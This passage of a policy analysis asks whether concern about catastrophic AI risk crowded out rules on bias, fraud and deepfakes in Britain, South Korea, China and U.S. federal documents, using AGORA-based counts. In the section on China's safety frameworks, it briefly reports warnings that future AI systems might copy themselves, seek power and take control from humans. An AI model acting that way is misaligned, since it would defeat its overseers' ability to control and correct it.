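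They also repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes remained. Some models still produced mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person".

This is the kind of research that critics of the summit wanted from the government, and a body created because of frontier risk carried it out. But the institute doesn't seem to have continued it. In the same paper, the institute said its next societal studies would focus on psychological effects and on what people believe. Its first published tests of leading models, in May 2024, covered cyberattack, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists posts from February 2024 to October 2026, none with bias in the title.

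The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, so testing for one danger probably left less time for testing for another. If work on catastrophic risk crowded out research on bias there, it probably did so in 2024, well before ministers announced any change.

### The renaming in February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on "the most serious risks", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

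In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding remit, which included discrimination, but it is consistent with most of what the institute had published.

The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the change alarmed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on people. The table compares the agency's testing priorities in 2023 with its plans and publications after it was renamed.

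| Subject | In the 2023 testing priorities | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Dropped as a focus |
| Privacy harms | Yes | Not a named priority |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Large experiments, published in *Science* |
| Effects on democracy | Yes | Study of voters who use chatbots for information |
| Psychological harm | Yes | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
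| Fraud | Only as part of cybercrime | Priority, with tests of how far models help fraudsters |
| Child sexual abuse images | No | Priority for a new team working with the Home Office |

The AI Security Institute did more on several present harms after its renaming than before. Its *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes the institute's work on society's resilience to AI as new that year. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities for the resilience team: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The team also planned to monitor how organizations use AI in education, health care and justice, where it might find discrimination.

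In a 2023 experiment, the institute tested whether AI career advice depended on the user's sex and social class. In its 2025 agenda, the institute dropped that question and planned to study whether people who take such advice end up better or worse off.

The government's wording fits the definition of a replacement, since the government removed bias from the institute's focus and gave the most serious risks as the reason. But weapons, cyberattack and loss of control had been priorities from the beginning, and the subjects that ministers added were mainly crimes that people already commit with AI. The change therefore favored some present harms over others more than it favored future risks over present ones.

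Foreign policy was probably one reason Kyle mentioned bias at all. Vice President Vance had given his Paris speech three days earlier, at a summit where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing declaration. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language resembled the American administration's. The list of posts contains nothing on freedom of speech either, so promising not to focus on it gave up no visible project and may have been aimed at Washington. The Americans didn't rename their institute until June, so Kyle was not copying that decision.

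### Where the work on bias went

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department was already dealing with bias and free speech. His examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant program, and AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying AI systems.

The grant program ended the following month. According to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the program paid out just over £465,000 to four projects, less than 0.5% of the taskforce's initial budget. The projects' results suggest the subject deserved more work. One team wrote near-identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups and had nine language models rank them for four jobs. The rankings showed racial and gender bias, and its direction varied by job. One model, for example, tended to prefer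 women for a human resources post and men for a software post. Another team studied software that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients and found it less accurate for people with short medical records.

Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that the program had "recently concluded" and named AI assurance as the continuing policy. Assurance can include tests for bias, but companies mostly choose whether to buy it and what to have tested. In a later written answer on algorithmic bias, the government cited the AI Security Institute's work as complementing its efforts.

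British law still gives people some protection. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in jobs, housing and services whether or not a computer is involved, and data protection law covers automated decisions. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited these protections when a member of Parliament asked about bias in December 2025. His department told the human rights committee, according to a UK Parliament transcript, that organizations using AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

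That makes an employer responsible for a model it did not build and usually cannot inspect. The institute can test models before release, so it was well placed to find a bias that thousands of employers would otherwise have to discover separately. No other British body has clearly taken over that job. Regulators can act after harm occurs, but they told the same committee in February 2026 that they were short of money, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 of them share responsibility for AI.

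A reorganization in July 2026 divided responsibility for the subject further. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the breakup of Kyle's old department. AI strategy and the institute went to the Cabinet Office, online safety and disinformation to the culture department, and the equality office to the housing ministry. The fact sheet does not name a department responsible for AI assurance.

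Witnesses before the human rights committee mainly blamed the government's approach to AI rather than attention to catastrophic risk. They called the approach "deregulatory", according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*, and expected it to fail against harms that spread as fast as software does.

### British legislation up to late 2026

In one sentence of its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. If catastrophic-risk policy crowds out present-harm policy, Labour should have made more progress on the first promise than on the second.

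The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, kept the second promise by making it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offense has been in force since February 2026. The government also used its Crime and Policing Bill to outlaw AI tools designed to make images of child sexual abuse. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, included an intention to legislate on frontier models, but ministers kept postponing the bill, and Britain still has no such statute. When a member of Parliament asked in May 2026 how the government was making AI development responsible, Narayan cited the institute, AI assurance and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily.

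The Data (Use and Access) Act also weakened one present-harm protection. Previously, a company could let software alone make a decision with serious consequences for someone, such as refusing a loan, in only a few circumstances, for instance with the person's explicit consent. Companies can now generally do so if they tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and reach a human. The stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

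The removal of the old restriction was unrelated to catastrophic-risk policy. The government first consulted on scrapping it in September 2021, to reduce burdens on business, and a Conservative bill of July 2022 would have relaxed it. Both came before ChatGPT. Britain also had no frontier AI statute, so the restriction cannot have been traded for one.

Britain has expanded its law on present harms in some areas and cut it back in others, without adopting any binding rules on frontier AI. The strongest evidence for crowding out is in staffing and money. Britain built a well-funded public body to test frontier models but no comparable body for discrimination.

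### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the AI industry. Its rules for companies, like the EU's, have two main parts, one for sensitive uses and another for the largest models.

The first part covers "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The listed areas include hiring, loans, medical care, school assessment, public benefits, police use of biometric data, energy and nuclear facilities. A company that provides such a system must:

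- tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI
- plan how to manage its risks and protect users
- explain its results and main criteria, as far as this is technically possible
- have people supervise it
- keep records of these measures

It must also try to assess the system's effects on basic rights, but the wording requires only an effort.

The second part applies to systems trained with more computation than a threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations. The government also added conditions about how advanced and how risky a system is. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. This article of the law does not mention weapons or loss of control. The threshold suggests that legislators were thinking of frontier models, but a ministry could use the duty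 to ask developers about discrimination.

The penalties are small for both parts. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, for failing to notify users, for failing to appoint a local representative if they are foreign, or for disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that ignores its safety duties, or a lender's supplier that cannot explain a loan refusal, would first receive such an order. The ministry also promised at least a year without fines. For now, both parts bind very few companies. Officials reportedly said at the start that no existing model met all the conditions for the frontier duties, and that fully self-driving vehicles were about the only high-impact systems in use.

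An earlier South Korean bill shows what legislators wanted before the alarm about extinction. An Assembly subcommittee approved it in February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter. The bill would have set duties for high-risk uses, with no compute threshold, and it included the principle that companies could release new AI first and face regulation later. The country's human rights commission objected to that principle. The bill expired with the Assembly's term in May 2024. The final Act dropped the principle, kept duties for sensitive uses and added the frontier rules.

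This makes South Korea a fairly clear case of addition. While it was working on the Act, the same Assembly made possessing or watching sexual deepfakes punishable by up to three years in prison. It did so in September 2024, after a scandal over deepfake images of students shared on the messaging service Telegram. Since March 2024, a separate privacy law has let people refuse some fully automated decisions or demand an explanation.

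Civil society groups still found the Act's protections weak. It bans no uses of AI, and its duties fall on companies that supply AI products or services. An employer or hospital that uses another company's system counts as a user, so the Act protects it instead of regulating it. A rejected job applicant may have no direct claim under the Act against the employer or the supplier. The 2023 bill also emphasized industry, and a wish to help Korean companies compete explains the weak protections better than fear of catastrophic risk does.

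### China's binding rules

China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began writing binding rules on particular kinds of AI before other countries were widely debating whether AI could cause human extinction.

| Subject | In force | Main duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | March 2022 | Let users turn off personalized recommendations; don't use algorithms to charge people unfairly different prices; protect children, older people and delivery workers |
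| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | Label content that could mislead; get consent from people whose faces or voices users edit |
| Chatbots and other generative AI | August 2023 | Prevent discrimination; protect personal data; assess and register services that could influence public opinion |
| Marks on AI-made content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file |

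China's AI rules address several harms that Western critics name, including unfair treatment by algorithms and fake images, but they are also tools of political control. The chatbot rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", and registration lets officials see which services might shape opinion. A rule against false information can protect fraud victims and also silence government critics, so more Chinese rules on harm do not simply mean more protection for people.

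Chinese officials test chatbots against a detailed standard. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks that developers have to check for, and loss of control is not among them. The document groups the risks into five categories, with eight concerning political and other forbidden content, nine discrimination, five commercial wrongdoing, seven the rights of individuals, and two accuracy in specialized services.

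The regulator did weaken one set of rules on present harms. Its draft for generative AI, published in April 2023, required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and included specific fines. The July version required only that companies take effective measures to improve the data, dropped those fines and exempted systems not offered to the public. Chinese companies and academics had warned that the draft would hold the industry back. The regulator did not replace the provisions it cut with any on catastrophic risk, so this was another removal unrelated to catastrophic-risk policy.

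### The 2024 and 2025 safety frameworks

Catastrophic risk appears mainly in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework is voluntary guidance, but in China such documents often indicate what regulators will require next.

The first version already covered both kinds of risk. It listed biased algorithms, privacy violations, fraud and widening social inequality. It also warned that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans.

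The 2025 version gives catastrophic risk more space. It adds a principle on preventing loss of control, expands the passage on weapons and discusses the dangers of models that anyone can download. It also proposes grading risks by the setting in which a system operates, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

The revision expanded the section on present harms too. It kept discrimination and added material on job losses, effects on education, and users who become emotionally dependent on humanlike chatbots. The text is nonbinding, however.

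Of the new concerns, harm to chatbot users moved toward enforceable law first. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for humanlike chatbots. They would require companies to bring in a human when a user talks explicitly about suicide, remind people who chat for more than two hours to take a break, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. No similarly detailed rule addressed the framework's warnings about loss of control. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but gives developers no specific duty to test for weapons knowledge.

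Some Chinese experts defend this order of priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the China-based World Internet Conference. Zeng had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances. The study, which does not represent any government's position, treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems. It treats catastrophic risks as still too poorly understood to rank with these, but calls for assessing them in advance.

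Qiao and colleagues therefore recommend quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and tests before release and a way to shut the system down for potentially irreversible ones. They also examined how prepared 24 countries were and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

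## Counts across hundreds of AI policy documents

People tend to write about controversial laws, which may not be typical. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting hundreds of documents, recording which risks each one addresses, and comparing the totals. Several recent counts draw on the same archive, so their results depend heavily on its rules for what to include.

### How AGORA collects documents

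AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, was built with help from researchers at Purdue University and belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown's CSET. The archive held more than 1,000 laws and policies by June 2026, according to the Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026).

According to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, a document is included if a screener decides that it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. A rule on algorithmic decisions or synthetic media can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence", but a passing mention of AI is not enough. Screeners split up large laws that are mostly about other subjects. The annual defense authorization act, for instance,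 becomes many separate AGORA documents, each covering one AI provision.

An annotator then reads each document and decides which of 77 labels apply, and a second annotator checks the work. To test this method, Arnold and colleagues gave the same 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. Agreement between the pairs averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was as low as 0.43 on some labels.

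AGORA generally leaves out laws that predate modern AI, even if they apply to it. For example, it excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include guidance on how the act applies to a racially biased algorithm. A legislature that relies on its existing civil rights law will therefore look inactive in the archive. The rule also excludes old laws against hacking and biological weapons, so it lowers the totals for both present harms and catastrophic risk. It probably lowers the total for present harms more, because existing law already covers much of the discrimination and fraud involving AI, but little of it covers the training of a dangerous model.

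The Emerging Technology Observatory tries to include every federal AI law, bill and regulation since 2020 in AGORA, according to its *Documentation*. It collects state and foreign documents case by case, so a count based on AGORA covers mostly federal documents.

### What Congress enacted, 2020 to 2025

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025), a pair of posts for the Emerging Technology Observatory, examines the 147 AGORA documents that come from laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Defense authorization acts account for 111 of them. The other 36 come from 19 laws, some mainly about subjects such as energy conservation or airport operations.

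Those figures depend heavily on the unit of counting. One of the 147 documents is a section of the 2024 defense act that orders a pilot program on using AI to manage aerial refueling, and it counts as much as a national privacy law would.

The defense act for fiscal year 2023 contributed the most AI provisions. Congress passed it in December 2022, three months before the letter calling for a pause, so alarm about extinction did not create the focus on military AI.

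According to the second Emerging Technology Observatory post, most of the provisions order studies, fund research or training, assess AI's effects, bring officials and companies together, or call for further policy, and very few set performance requirements for AI systems. So by March 2025, Congress had written few binding AI rules on either present harms or catastrophic risk, and a new topic could not have displaced many existing rules. The count stops two months before Trump signed the Take It Down Act.

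Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam also found that about twice as many documents directly address AI "risks" as directly address AI "harms". This doesn't show crowding out, because of how AGORA defines the two words. A risk is a property of a system that makes harm more or less likely, such as bias, poor security or unreliability. A harm is the consequence, such as an injury, a financial loss or a violation of someone's rights.

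Both categories therefore mix present harms with catastrophic risk. The risks category includes a duty to audit hiring software for racial bias and a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks. The harms category includes a study of the online exploitation of soldiers' personal information and an assessment of the threat from drone swarms. The two-to-one ratio mostly shows that Congress writes about the qualities of systems, above all their security, more often than about what happens to people.

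### The MIT governance map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogs the dangers of AI, has sorted the same archive in a way that better suits the crowding-out question. Its list of 24 risks has separate entries for discrimination, fraud, weapons and AI that pursues its own goals. The project used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate how well each document covers each risk.

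The April 2026 update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extends the map to more than 1,000 documents and also sorts them by industry, the stage of AI development they address, and legal status. The current findings come from a copy of the archive made on 23 March 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

The map's five most-covered risks are security holes in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five least-covered are the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI agents, devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental damage. Discrimination and weapons are in neither group.

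An earlier commentary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, interprets the pattern as legislators preferring "model safety" to "human centered risks". That preference isn't a finding about catastrophe, because the top entries are security and reliability, which matter as much for a hospital's diagnostic software as for a frontier model, and the commentary's example of a human-centered risk is the welfare of AI systems. The later commentary more cautiously suggests that well-covered topics may be more mature or fit existing legal concepts better.

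### Hung and colleagues' count of federal documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the MIT ratings to study 684 federal documents. The most recent major step in each one's history, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of the 24 risks, a document has one of three scores:

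1. The document does not mention the risk.
2. It mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures against it.
3. It has "good coverage", meaning explicit measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more.

A document gets one of the top two scores only if it addresses the risk itself. General language about oversight is not supposed to count.

From these scores Hung and colleagues calculate two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention it, and depth is the share of those mentions that reach good coverage. For unfair discrimination, 87 documents mention the risk and 37 cover it well:

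breadth = 87 / 684 = 12.7%

depth = 37 / 87 = 42.5%

Multiplying the two gives 5.4%, the share of all 684 documents with good coverage of discrimination. The table lists the corresponding figures for the risks closest to present harms and to catastrophic risk.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
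| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 32 | 38% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Cyberattack, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |

The counts in the fraud and weapons rows may be swapped, because an appendix to the paper prints the definitions of these two risks the wrong way round. Only 20% of the documents in the fraud row mention the finance industry, which would be less surprising if they were about weapons. But the fraud category also includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, so the low figure could be correct.

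Privacy has the most mentions in the table. Fewer documents mention discrimination than weapons, but a similar share of each group goes into detail. AI that pursues its own goals, the danger most closely associated with warnings of extinction, appears in only 38 documents, and only ten of those cover it well. If those warnings had taken over federal policy, far more documents should address it. Federal officials seem to have taken up the part of the catastrophic-risk agenda that resembles ordinary national security.

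One document may mention several risks, so adding up the rows would count some documents more than once. Between 184 and 515 documents mention at least one of the four present harms in the table, depending on how many documents appear in more than one row. Between 123 and 273 mention at least one of the three catastrophic risks. Because these ranges overlap, the published totals don't show which group appears in more documents.

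*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the language of 91 policies matched five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Most policies matched several aims at once, and the pattern held in a test on 883 AGORA documents. The 20 policies chosen as examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on national security (54.7 out of 100) than on safety and security (53.3). Documents about safety also had substantial scores on civil rights. These results fit the layering view better than the idea of two separate agendas, although the method tends to push scores toward the middle.

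### Industries and existing law

Hung and colleagues also compared their counts with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable 14 industries and public sectors are to each risk. For finance and insurance, the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks. Only 93 of the 684 documents mention the industry, while 415 mention national security. Finance has the largest gap between the experts' ratings and the number of documents that mention it.

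The paper's main caution is that finance and health care already have extensive regulation, most of which AGORA leaves out. A bank that uses software to refuse a loan, for example, must still obey fair lending laws. A critic could reasonably see this gap as neglect of borrowers and fraud victims in favor of the military. The gap is a reason to check the industry, but finding out whether its customers lack protection would require reading the banking laws.

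Existing law may also explain uneven coverage, without any competition between causes. Hung and colleagues note that risks with an established regulatory category, such as privacy and security, tend to come up more often. Risks without one, including interactions among AI agents, get little attention even though experts worry about them. Some of these neglected risks are futuristic, and others, such as worse jobs, are already familiar.

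### How reliable the counts are

The language model's ratings have had limited checking. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. A larger validation study was still under way in 2026.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model sometimes marks a risk as covered when a document contains only general language about governance. These errors could change the comparison in the table. If a fifth of the 112 mentions of weapons and cyberattack were false, about 90 would remain, almost the same as the 87 for discrimination. False mentions of discrimination would widen the gap again, and nobody has published error rates for each risk.

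The MIT team concluded that the model's understanding of "governance failure" was too poor to support the finding that this was among the most-covered risks. Hung and colleagues still list it among the four risks that more than 30% of federal documents mention. This shows that a precise percentage can come from an unreliable rating, although the category isn't central to the question of crowding out.

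The count also mixes laws with proposals. Among the documents in the full archive that the model classed as binding law, only 43% have been enacted, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Another 46% are defunct, and the rest are still proposals. A defunct bill on bioweapons therefore adds as much to the total as a privacy law in force. This may be acceptable for the narrow claim that catastrophic risk takes up lawmakers' attention, since drafting a bill takes attention whether or not it passes, but it is a serious flaw for the claim that people lose protection.

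A document can also mention a harm in order to remove a protection against it. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it or grant an exemption. Trump's December 2025 order against state laws mentions algorithmic discrimination only to criticize Colorado's law against it, but a measure based on subject matter could count that as attention to the problem. Hung and colleagues' top score requires measures against a risk, which should exclude most such cases, but their breadth figures are more likely to include them.

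Finally, Hung and colleagues left out the states, which passed most of the binding American rules on AI. The 684 documents don't include California's laws on chatbots, sexual deepfakes and automated firing, or the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The federal figures may therefore misrepresent how well Americans are protected, even if every rating is correct.

### A scoring of 21 instruments

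A smaller scoring exercise from 2026 seems more favorable to the crowding-out claim. One analyst chose 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies and rated each against 29 risks. The scores averaged 0.64 on a scale where 0 meant no mention, 1 a mention without working provisions, 2 specific provisions, and 3 provisions backed by enforcement.

The alignment and control category, which is close to loss of human control in this reference, had the highest average, at 1.04. Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67, human and societal risks 0.35 and economic risks 0.30. On these figures, catastrophic risk gets two to three times as much coverage as AI's social and economic effects.

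Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of documents. The analyst selected them partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which they wrote mainly to address catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic risks. Including more laws on hiring, credit and deepfakes would have produced different averages.

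One advantage of the scoring over the larger counts is that it treats enforcement separately. Only 2% of the ratings reached 3. Nearly all of those were for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and none were for company policies. Voluntary policies on catastrophic risk may therefore take up a good deal of space in a collection like this without creating or removing any enforceable rights.

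### Before and after spring 2023

Crowding out happens over time, but none of these figures measures change. Hung and colleagues combine six years of documents, so their totals can't show whether attention to discrimination fell as attention to catastrophe rose. No published count appears to compare coverage before and after spring 2023.

Two other projects come close to providing the evidence needed. The ACLU (2026) and Brown University analyzed 1,804 state and federal bills, but the bills start in 2023, so they can't be compared with an earlier period. Carvão and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ha that covers 204 bills introduced in Congress from 2021 to 2024. That period is suitable, but Ha worked from summaries of 10 to 50 words, grouping them by vocabulary and measuring how positive or negative they sounded. Summaries that short can't show which protections a bill contained.

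The data for a proper test are available. Arnold and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers could use AGORA to study how priorities change over time, and anyone can download the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026). Its records are designed to hold the dates of a document's proposal and latest activity. The proposal date is the better choice. Hung and colleagues found that some provisions took as long as 664 days to become law, so a researcher who used the later date could mistake a provision drafted in 2022 for a response to the extinction statement of 2023.

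The researcher would need to report numbers as well as shares, because the total number of bills was growing so fast. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) counts 88 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. A subject's share could have halved between those years even as its number of bills rose slightly.

The cause of a change would be hard to identify even with a careful comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months before the pause letter, and its release gave lawmakers separate reasons to write about fraud, copying and fake images.

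Comparing committees could help narrow this down, because ChatGPT's release affected all of them at once but only some took up catastrophic risk. A researcher could match each bill to the committee that received it, then compare how fast the number of present-harm bills grew in committees that took up catastrophic risk and in those that didn't. Slower growth in the first group would be some of the best evidence yet for crowding out, provided the two groups had similar trends before 2023.
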